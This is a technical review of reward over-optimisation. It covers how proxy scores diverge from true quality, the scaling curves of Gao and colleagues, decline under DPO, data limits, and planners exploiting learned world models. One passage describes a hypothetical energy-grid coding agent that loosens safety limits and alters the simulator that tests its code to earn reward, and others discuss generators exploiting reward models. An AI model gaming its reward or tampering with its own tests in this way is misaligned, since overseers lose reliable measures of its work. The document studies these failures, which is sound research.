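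When the evaluator's error depends on the true value, selecting for higher scores can lower the average true value even if the evaluator is right on average. In one of the paper's examples, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator scores everything correctly except mediocre outputs, those worth between −1 and 1. Their scores include an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Outputs that score above 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32. A score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from an overrated mediocre output as from an excellent one. As the cutoff rises further, the average true value approaches 1, not the zero given in the paper, because the better mediocre outputs need less error to reach a high score. With either limit, the average true value does not grow indefinitely.

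### Trade-offs at the edge of what is possible

A score can also mislead without any bizarre outputs, because raising it uses up something else that people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with several valued attributes, where limited resources force trade-offs between them and the proxy includes only some. They prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

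Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because these are hard to measure. Suppose the system starts with 3 units of each counted attribute and 6.4 of each omitted one, for an overall value of 18.8. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, overall value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If it keeps going, revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and overall value drops to 14.1.

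The loss in this example is bounded. A loss can grow without limit only if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Steadily diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to meet the second condition, given some technical assumptions.

Real systems satisfy some of these assumptions. In the summarisation task, the length limit meant that including one detail left less room for others. But a reward model takes the whole text as input and can give some weight to anything its labellers noticed, so it is less likely than a formula such as ROUGE to omit a quality completely. Omission is most plausible for qualities that labellers cannot check, such as whether a claim about an obscure source is true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell link clickbait and online polarisation to engagement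 metrics, but they do not test their model on data from a real platform.

Limits on which policies are possible can also make the true reward fall, even when the proxy omits nothing. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. The achievable combinations form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. If the proxy and true directions are less than 90 degrees apart, improving the proxy at first improves the true reward too. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can no longer move straight ahead. It then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

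A walker who wants to go east has instructions to go north-east. At first, following the instructions also takes the walker east. Then the walker meets a fence that runs slightly west of north. Following it north still counts as progress towards the north-east, but every ten metres north takes the walker three metres west. A smaller angle between the instructed direction and the real goal makes it less likely that the walker will turn away from the goal in this way.

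Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true reward in small simulated environments such as grids and branching trees. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. These proxies were fixed formulas with no training data, so the decline did not depend on unfamiliar inputs. The percentage depends on the environments and random rewards the researchers chose, and is not an estimate for language models.

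Karwowski and colleagues also derived a stopping rule that prevents the decline if the developer knows an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. The rule worked in all their tests, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The geometric argument should in principle apply to text generation, which is also a series of choices. In practice, the angle is hard to determine because it depends on the unknown true reward. They suggest estimating it from expert judgements.

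An agent that acts repeatedly can also magnify a single error in the proxy by returning to the state where it occurs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small problem in which the proxy is correct everywhere except at an intermediate step on the way to the real goal, where it gives one-twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary, low-reward state. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay forever at the intermediate step, the only state where the proxy is wrong.

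### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a score must contain before a highly capable system can safely maximise it. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score an outcome regardless of how the system brought it about.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as any performance below a threshold, which they set between the performance of two robots. The first is controlled by an untrained network, so it falls over and does little harm. The second is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary reward unrelated to anyone's wishes, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Random behaviour is therefore safe in their model, and the danger comes from competence.

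To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

bits required ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is a KL divergence that compares the safety threshold with the results of maximising an arbitrary reward, and it grows as those results get worse. The designer fixes the objective before knowing which outcomes will be possible, so if any given outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the objective must include about a billion acceptable alternatives.

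With a threshold of 0.5 and arbitrary rewards that achieve about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. That is only 300 megabytes or less, but a choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so labellers would have to make over two billion comparisons to supply them all. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger totals, because they think that specifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes. The bound counts information from any source, however, so whatever a reward model learns about people's preferences from ordinary text would also count.

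The proof assumes that people's preferences are independent of what turns out to be possible, that the agent maximises the proxy completely, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with real reward models, such as the summary reward model that generalised from Reddit posts to news articles. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that grouping helps little if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The extended proof still assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about the others, and they leave richer forms of generalisation to future work.

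The assumption of complete maximisation does not clearly hold either. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly maximising anything once in use. They leave open when such models are safe. Their main example is a hypothetical coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages. Protective shutdowns cause most of the outages, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then alters the simulator that tests its code. A designer could patch either failure after noticing it. The theorem concerns how many failures remain unnoticed, and nobody has measured that number for any real reward model.

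Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy containing that much information and a level of optimisation that together do better than acting without any information. The proof assumes only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof does not show how to find the right level, which depends on the true reward that the designer could not write down.

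## How true quality rises and falls as optimisation continues

For a real evaluator, the only way to find out how much optimisation helps is to measure it, and most later work builds on the measurements of Gao and colleagues. They trained small proxy reward models on labels from a larger reward model, which supplied the gold reward. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO. The average gold reward rose at first and later fell.

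### Two fitted curves

The researchers plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, and found that a different formula fitted each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the original generator, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient a mostly determines the early rise, and b mostly determines the later decline. Both depend on the optimisation method and the reward model.

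Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes. They tried versions without this defect, but those either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after drawing at most 1,000 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 6 nats by the usual formula. They then drew up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold reward followed the prediction. For reinforcement learning they could only run a weaker test, fitting the early part of curves they had already seen and checking the fit against the rest.

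This test concerns the number of draws more than the true distance. According to Beirami and colleagues, the usual KL formula is reliable if n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. With 60,000 draws, every answer would need a probability far below one in 3.6 billion, and a two-word answer is probably more likely than that. However, the researchers calculated d directly from n, so the prediction still holds for how quality changes with the number of draws.

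They had less success with the proxy reward. It grew roughly in proportion to d, but no simple formula predicted it well.

The square root has a simple explanation for small changes. If optimisation shifts probability slightly towards high-scoring outputs, raising the average score by s standard deviations, the KL divergence is about s²/2, so s is about √(2 × KL). True quality rises by s times its correlation with the score, measured in standard deviations of true quality.

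Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive this result along with a correction for slightly larger changes:

gain ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with B in place of −b. The researchers estimated A and B from items that several people had rated, then predicted the gain on other items. For summaries, translations and stories, the two terms together predicted better than the first alone. They tested this only up to 0.10 nats, about half the distance reached by choosing the better of two draws. Within that range, a negative B means gains are slowing, and Choi and colleagues warn against reading it as a forecast of decline. The early rise has a theoretical basis and some support from human ratings, while the evidence for the later fall comes from experiments at much greater distances.

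### Finding the peak

The best-of-n formula expands to a × d − b × d². Its slope, a − 2b × d, reaches zero at

d = a/2b

where the gain is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak.) The gain is back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance in d and four times the distance in nats.

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b × log d, so the peak is at

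d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gain there is b × d. The formula returns to zero at exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times as far in d and 7.4 times as far in nats.

The table uses invented coefficients, chosen to give round numbers. Best-of-n has a = 1 and reinforcement learning has a = 0.6, with b = 0.25 for both.

| KL divergence (nats) | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
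|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 50 | not feasible | – | 0.78 |
| 100 | not feasible | – | 0.24 |

With best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws. Six draws give three-quarters of the maximum gain, and increasing from 147 draws to 60,000 loses a third of it. With reinforcement learning, true quality peaks at d = exp(1.4), about 4.1, or 16.4 nats.

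Neither formula can hold at every distance, because both predict that quality eventually falls without limit. With enough draws, best-of-n picks the possible answer that the proxy scores highest. More draws then don't change the answer, so quality levels off, as it did at −2 in the blind-spot example.

### What a better evaluator changes

With the generator and the amount of data fixed, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly logarithmically with its number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, so the curves differed only in b.

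Halving b from 0.25 to 0.125 in the best-of-n example would double the peak gain to 2 and move the peak from 4 nats to 16. Reaching the peak would then take 24 million draws, so users would not see the decline in practice.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to the Goodhart effects described earlier. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the gap between its slope and a as regressional, meaning that part of the apparent gain was noise from the start. They expect b to come mostly from extremal effects, as outputs move away from the reward model's training data. If so, a larger reward model is more robust on unfamiliar outputs. They did not measure how unfamiliar the outputs were, so the experiment did not test their interpretation separately.

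More data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients varied less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size ranked pairs barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that number, all proxies improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

A small dataset also means fewer training steps, which alone could have produced the threshold. Gao and colleagues tested this by training proxies for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. The average loss on test pairs fell only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing would give 0.693. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so new comparisons helped far more than repetition. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to get past the threshold, but the researchers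 note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be specific to their set-up.

They also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how they reached that loss, but their data supported this only weakly. If it were true, a developer could judge a proxy's robustness without optimising anything against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models by accuracy, a measure related to test loss, and found that models with similar accuracy could lead to generators of different quality. The blind-spot example shows how this can happen.

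### Why nats do not compare methods

At 10 nats, the best-of-n column in the table is already falling while the reinforcement learning column is still rising. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for both the improvement and the decline, so the difference at 10 nats does not show that it is safer.

Best-of-n always samples from the original generator, so its distance from that generator grows roughly as log n. Reinforcement learning starts each update from the result of the previous one, and without a KL penalty its distance grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

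Some of that distance is unrelated to the score. A generator that learned to open every answer with the same harmless phrase would move several nats without becoming better or worse. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while moving the generator only a few nats.

When the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

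Even within reinforcement learning, the coefficients depend on the training setup, so a developer cannot take a safe number of nats from someone else's experiment. Gao and colleagues mostly kept PPO's default settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends. *SimHack* (2026), a study of when generators begin to exploit their rewards, found that changing the learning rate, the order of the training tasks or the number of sampled outputs could greatly shift the onset, even with the same starting generator.

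### Decline without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the ideal generator under a KL penalty. Turning the formula round gives the score that would make a given generator ideal:

score = β × log(probability now / probability at the start) + a constant for each prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the generator until its implied scores match people's choices, so the generator is in effect its own reward model. DPO draws no new samples during training and does not search for high scores, so it might seem to have nothing to over-optimise.

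Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found a decline in quality. They trained generators of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which each apply a different loss to the same implied score. They used seven values of β to vary how far the generators could move from their starting point, then used GPT-4 to judge how often the generators' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

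With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the generators moved further. When β was low, which let the generators move a long way, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Overfitting to repeated data cannot explain this, because the generators had not yet seen any comparison twice. The 1-billion-parameter generator started to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

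Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the generator. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally probable at the start, and the data contains two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal probability. A generator that splits its outputs evenly between A and B achieves this, but so does one that almost always gives the unrated third answer and gives A and B equally rarely. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many different generators can fit them equally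 well.

To see whether training uses that freedom, the researchers built a toy problem in which they trained a small network on a single comparison to choose a path through a branching tree. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, although DPO's results varied a lot between runs. The preferred path's probability could also fall, because the loss depends only on the ratio between its probability and the rejected path's.

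In the summarisation experiments, accuracy in ranking pairs by the implied scores again predicted the win rate poorly. The two had little or no relation for DPO and SLiC. They had a weak relation for IPO, but it disappeared when the researchers compared generators of the same size. Quality still declined, and may have declined more, when the training corrected for length, so long summaries do not fully explain the decline.

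Over-optimisation therefore does not require a separate reward model. It is enough for a generator to learn from comparisons that leave most outputs unrated and then move far from where it began.

### How much a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, in nats, the gain that a developer can achieve grows like

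√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Further optimisation does not help when there are too few comparisons to guide it, nor do extra comparisons when the generator is not allowed to change.

The theory treats alignment as a selection problem. There is a large stock of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each answer is suitable with probability p. A system that has seen M comparisons chooses a suitable answer, and its choices must stay within K nats, on average, of those of a starting generator that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain over that generator can be at most

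σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The two limits have separate proofs. The proof for K uses a standard inequality between averages and KL divergence, which shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit for M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and the system can do no better than pick the best of them. The largest of N normal values averages no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. This gives the second limit, except for the added 1, which is a small allowance for prompts that no compared answer suits.

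Aouad and colleagues also prove that a system can come close to this bound. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the system draws about e^K of the group's suitable answers and picks the highest-ranked, much as best-of-n does. If the labels are noisy, it ranks the answers by their share of wins instead. The system uses only about √(2M) answers, but log √M is half of log M, so for large M and K the gain is smaller by at most a factor of about √2.

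The maximum gain grows slowly with more data because it depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every answer suited every prompt, 600 comparisons would cap the gain at about 3.8σ and 300,000 would cap it at about 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data would raise the cap by 37%.

To test the formula, the researchers used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an open reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the gold reward. It labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the researchers evaluated each after training on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also used tilting, which reweights the sampled answers by e^(score/β) to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

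For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, and a line in log M explained 99.0%. Lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. The table compares the √(log M) and log M fits in four of the settings. In the noisy settings, labels followed the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | Fit of √(log M) | Fit of log M | p-value for the difference |
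|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.39 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

With the smallest proxy, the tests could not separate the two formulas, and noisy labels slightly favoured log M. The two larger proxies with exact labels gave significant differences in favour of the square-root formula. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range, and a linear function of one predicts the other with a fit of about 0.998. The experiment is good evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but only modest evidence for the square-root formula.

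The curve shows the combined effect of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training, because the researchers added data by adding prompts and trained on 600 comparisons per step. The proxy with the least data took one training step on two prompts, while the one with the most took 500 steps on 1,000 prompts.

A wider gap between the theory and the test concerns generalisation. In the theory, a comparison carries information only about the two answers in it, but in the test the proxies scored new answers to prompts that were not in their training data, and they succeeded because they generalised. Aouad and colleagues let p stand loosely for generalisation, but they do not derive it from the properties of networks. The gold rewards were not normally distributed either. In the four prompts the researchers examined, low scores stretched further from the average than high ones. The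 formula fitted even though its assumptions did not hold exactly, so the fit does not confirm the mechanism.

The theorem also does not by itself explain why quality falls. It limits the attainable gain, and that limit stays flat once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). The proof that a system can approach the limit uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Raising this proxy's average score always raises the average gold reward by the same amount, so a larger K never does harm with this proxy. Quality falls only if the proxy departs from this ideal, as trained networks do when they overrate unfamiliar answers. The advice to let K grow in line with log(pM) is a sound guide to when further optimisation stops helping, but the theory does not predict how much quality a developer would lose by going further.

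### When the gold reward is itself a model

Gao and colleagues published the answers that best-of-n selected for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Their smallest published example of a good choice was "A sponge", selected from ten draws, which the gold model scored 0.48. From 30,000 draws, best-of-n selected an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, which the gold model scored 0.55. The gold model's score defines true quality in this experiment, so the pothole answer counts as better.

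Averaging over many prompts smooths out individual oddities like this, but not errors that the gold model makes consistently. If the proxy shares such an error, exploiting it raises both scores and counts as real improvement, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and their proxies and gold model all came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues used different families for the two, which makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out.

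Larger reward models do not always match human preferences better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested reward models on pairs that people had judged. A model with 70 billion parameters agreed with the human choice 66.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for one with 340 billion and 57.2% for one with 1.8 billion. Even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%, because people often disagree about such pairs, but these models are still far from interchangeable with a human judge.

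*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project that built simulated annotators to make such research cheaper, also provides the most useful check with real people. The researchers trained reward models on human choices between answers from a 7-billion-parameter generator, then optimised against them with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which trains the generator on its own best-of-n outputs. Crowdworkers compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model. As the reward model's score increased, the win rate rose and then fell, so the decline also occurs when people both label the training data and judge the results.

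The researchers repeated the experiment with two kinds of simulated annotator. With a pool of 13 prompted language models and a quarter of the training labels flipped at random, measured quality again rose and then fell. With GPT-4 and a single prompt, it did not decline, even though GPT-4 matched the majority human choice about as often as another person did (65% compared with 66%). Anyone relying on the GPT-4 results would have concluded that optimisation could safely go much further.

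Dubois and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how consistent the labels were. A single annotation disagreed with the majority of three at a rate of 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.10 for GPT-4. Inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which is easier to exploit. The decline was strongest when the simulation included both random flips and varied annotators. Inconsistency cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues saw a decline with labels that contained no randomness. But an experiment whose gold model is more consistent than people may overestimate how far optimisation can go before true quality starts to fall.

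The human results support the general shape of the curves but not the formulas. Dubois and colleagues plotted win rates against the reward model's score rather than KL divergence. They tested only a few levels of optimisation with a small group of crowdworkers, who tended to prefer longer answers.

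## How planners exploit a learned world model and a learned score

People can judge a language model's answer by reading it, but a plan's value depends on what happens when someone carries it out. A system that compares plans therefore has to predict their results. A generative planner proposes a plan, such as a series of movements for a robot. A world model, which has learned from recorded experience what tends to follow an action, predicts the outcome, and an evaluator scores that prediction. The planner then keeps the best plan, or adjusts it and tries again.

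### Two learned parts

Suppose a household robot has to put a glass in a cupboard with a closed door. One plan moves the glass straight forward. The world model has learned from few examples of closed doors, and it predicts that the glass will end up on the shelf. The evaluator correctly gives that outcome a high score, so the planner chooses the plan even though the predicted outcome is impossible.

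The gap between a plan's score and its true value has two parts:

predicted score − true value = (score of predicted outcome − score of real outcome) + (score of real outcome − true value of real outcome)

The first bracket is zero if the world model predicts the outcome correctly. The second bracket is the evaluator's error on an outcome that really happens, as when a reward model overrates a summary. A planner can raise its score by improving the true value or by enlarging either bracket. The theoretical paper *On Training in Imagination* (2026) similarly divides the error in an agent's predicted return (the total reward it collects) into one term for the world model and one for the reward model.

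The two errors can also combine. An impossible outcome predicted by the world model may be unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, so the evaluator may also score it wrongly.

A world model's errors are easier to detect than an evaluator's, because the robot can carry out the plan and compare what its camera records with the prediction. Finding an error in the evaluator usually requires a person to judge the result. But a check that requires carrying out the plan comes too late to prevent a harmful action.

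### Three ways to search for a plan

Tree search considers several actions, predicts where each leads, and explores further from the most promising results. MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, does this with a learned model. Tree search can exploit only the errors that occur on the branches it examines, but it favours branches that errors make look better than they are, just as best-of-n favours overrated answers.

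A planner can instead follow gradients. If the world model and evaluator are both neural networks, the planner can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the score, then adjust all the actions to raise it. The score's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the true value and the error, so the planner follows both. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes gradient-based methods as potentially very efficient but more vulnerable to model errors.

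The third approach, diffusion planning, began as a response to this problem. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022), Janner, Du and colleagues observe that powerful optimisers exploit learned models, often producing plans that resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. Researchers had often avoided this by using weaker search methods, such as trying random sequences of actions. Janner and colleagues instead built Diffuser, a planner that learns what whole plans look like.

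Diffuser represents a plan as a grid of numbers, with one column for each time step containing the robot's state and action. During training, the researchers add random noise to recordings of past behaviour, and the network learns to remove it. To plan, Diffuser starts with pure noise and removes it over many small steps, keeping the first state fixed at the robot's current one. A second network, trained on the same recordings, predicts each plan's total reward, and its predictions guide the noise removal towards plans with higher predicted reward. In this reward-guided version, the robot carries out the first action and then plans again.

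Diffuser proposes actions and predicts their results together, so one network serves as both the proposer and the world model. A plan is impossible if its actions would not produce the states predicted with them.

Janner and colleagues also tried Diffuser as an ordinary world model inside MPPI, a standard optimiser that samples many action sequences and combines the best. This did no better than random behaviour. They concluded that Diffuser succeeded because it planned and predicted together, not because its predictions were more accurate. MPPI may have failed because it exploited errors in the model, but in their maze tests it also did badly with the true dynamics, where there were no prediction errors to exploit.

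### What the guidance weight does

At each step of noise removal, Diffuser moves the plan in this direction:

∇ log p(plan) + ω × ∇ score(plan)

The symbol ∇ means the direction of steepest increase. The first term makes the plan more like the recordings, where p is the probability that the diffusion model gives it. The second raises the predicted reward, and ω is the guidance weight. Each step also adds a little fresh noise, except at the very end. Ideally, the finished plans follow the distribution

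guided probability ∝ p(plan) × e^(ω × score)

This is the same formula as for the ideal generator under a KL penalty, with ω in place of 1/β. A large guidance weight is therefore equivalent to a weak penalty.

For example, suppose the recorded plans for a walking robot differ only in speed, which is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average. The evaluator has learned to give one point for each extra unit of speed, but faster walking also makes the robot less stable, so the true value is speed − speed²/4. The realism term pulls a plan back towards the average with a strength equal to its speed, while the score pushes it towards higher speeds with a constant strength ω. These balance when speed equals ω, which is the average speed of the guided plans.

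| Guidance weight | KL divergence (nats) | Recorded plans at least this fast | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.003% | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.0000001% | 6 | −3 |

The true gain peaks at a weight of 2 and falls to zero at 4, while the predicted gain keeps rising. The realism term always favours realistic plans, but a large enough weight overrides it. In a real planner this term is also a learned estimate, so it becomes less reliable at speeds that are rare in the recordings.

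*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes choosing the weight as a balance between following the score and keeping the plan faithful to the training data. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) adds guidance from a learned transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, to keep each plan consistent with how the environment works. The transition model can also be wrong, which gives the planner another learned part to exploit. A planner can also avoid gradients. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that generates N candidate plans and keeps the one with the highest estimated return, which is best-of-n applied to plans.

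Guidance can push plans away from realistic ones even when the reward predictor has learned its task perfectly. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) traces this to how the predictor learns to score plans that are still noisy. Suppose a noisy plan is equally likely to become either of two finished plans, with scores of 0 and 4. With a guidance weight of 1, the correct value for steering is the logarithm of the average of e^score, about 3.3, but the usual training method teaches the network to predict the average score, 2.

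The slopes that steer the plan can therefore be wrong too. Lee and Choi argue that for some noisy plans the error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of values in the plan, so a plan four times as long could have at least twice the error. They do not show that the error for a typical plan comes close to this bound.

To correct the drift, Lee and Choi find recorded plans similar to the one being generated, then project the new plan onto the main directions in which those recordings vary, repeating this after every guided step. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, where a learned return predictor steers the plans, the correction raised Diffuser's average score from 77.5 to 82.8. One score rose by 19 points and another by only 0.3. The improvement suggests that drifting away from the recorded data had reduced performance, but achieved scores do not measure how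 much the predictor had overestimated the plans.

Lee and Choi's best-known examples are plans that pass through the walls of a maze. In their main test of this failure, the planner only had to connect a start to a goal and had no learned reward to increase. The test therefore shows that a diffusion model can generate impossible plans, but not that over-optimisation caused them. Researchers disagree about whether such plans fail harmlessly when a robot tries to carry them out.

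### Why long plans are easier to exploit

Suppose each step that a world model predicts has an independent 1% chance of being invalid, meaning that it could not really happen. A 100-step plan then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of containing at least one invalid step.

Many of these errors would leave a plan's score unchanged or lower it, and the planner would discard the low-scoring plans. But suppose one error in a hundred raises a plan's score above that of any valid plan. If any candidate contains such an error, the best-scoring plan will contain one too.

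| Steps in each plan | Plans with any invalid step | Plans with a profitable error | Chance that best of 10 has one | Chance that best of 1,000 has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

A random 100-step plan has a 1% chance of containing an error that inflates its score, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 such plans almost always contains one. The risk depends on the total number of steps the planner examines, so ten plans of 100 steps carry the same risk as 1,000 plans of one step.

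In practice, errors are not independent. One wrong prediction makes another more likely, because the next prediction starts from a state that may not exist. *World Models* explains how small errors can build up in this way and distort estimates of long-term return. Errors also cluster in unfamiliar situations, so fewer random plans contain an error, but a planner that finds such a situation can keep returning to it.

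Diffuser generates all the steps of a plan together, so it avoids the errors that build up when a model feeds each prediction into the next. A longer plan still has more places where neighbouring states might not fit together.

### When a world model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by comparing how two models rank policies. Suppose one model is reality and the other is a learned world model. They are exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

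J_real(A) > J_real(B) and J_model(B) > J_model(A)

Here J is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The definition depends on how policies are ranked, not on how accurate their values are. A world model that halved every policy's return would be inaccurate but unexploitable. One with tiny errors could still reverse the ranking of two policies with similar returns.

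The main theorem applies when the available policies include at least one policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Any learned model is then exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their true ranking, or all the policies have the same value in the model or in reality.

The argument compares the direction in which a small change to a policy raises its real value fastest with the direction that raises its predicted value fastest. If these differ, some change improves the policy in the model and makes it worse in reality. A small step that way gives policy B, and a small step the opposite way gives policy A. If the two directions agree throughout a small region, the model and reality must rank all policies identically, because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The theorem still applies if the agent considers only policies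 that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

This result proves that a reversal exists, but the reversal could be trivially small, and a planner might never find it. The paper therefore also asks when A's lead in reality and B's lead in the model cannot both exceed a chosen amount, ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the longest horizon that guarantees this is

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

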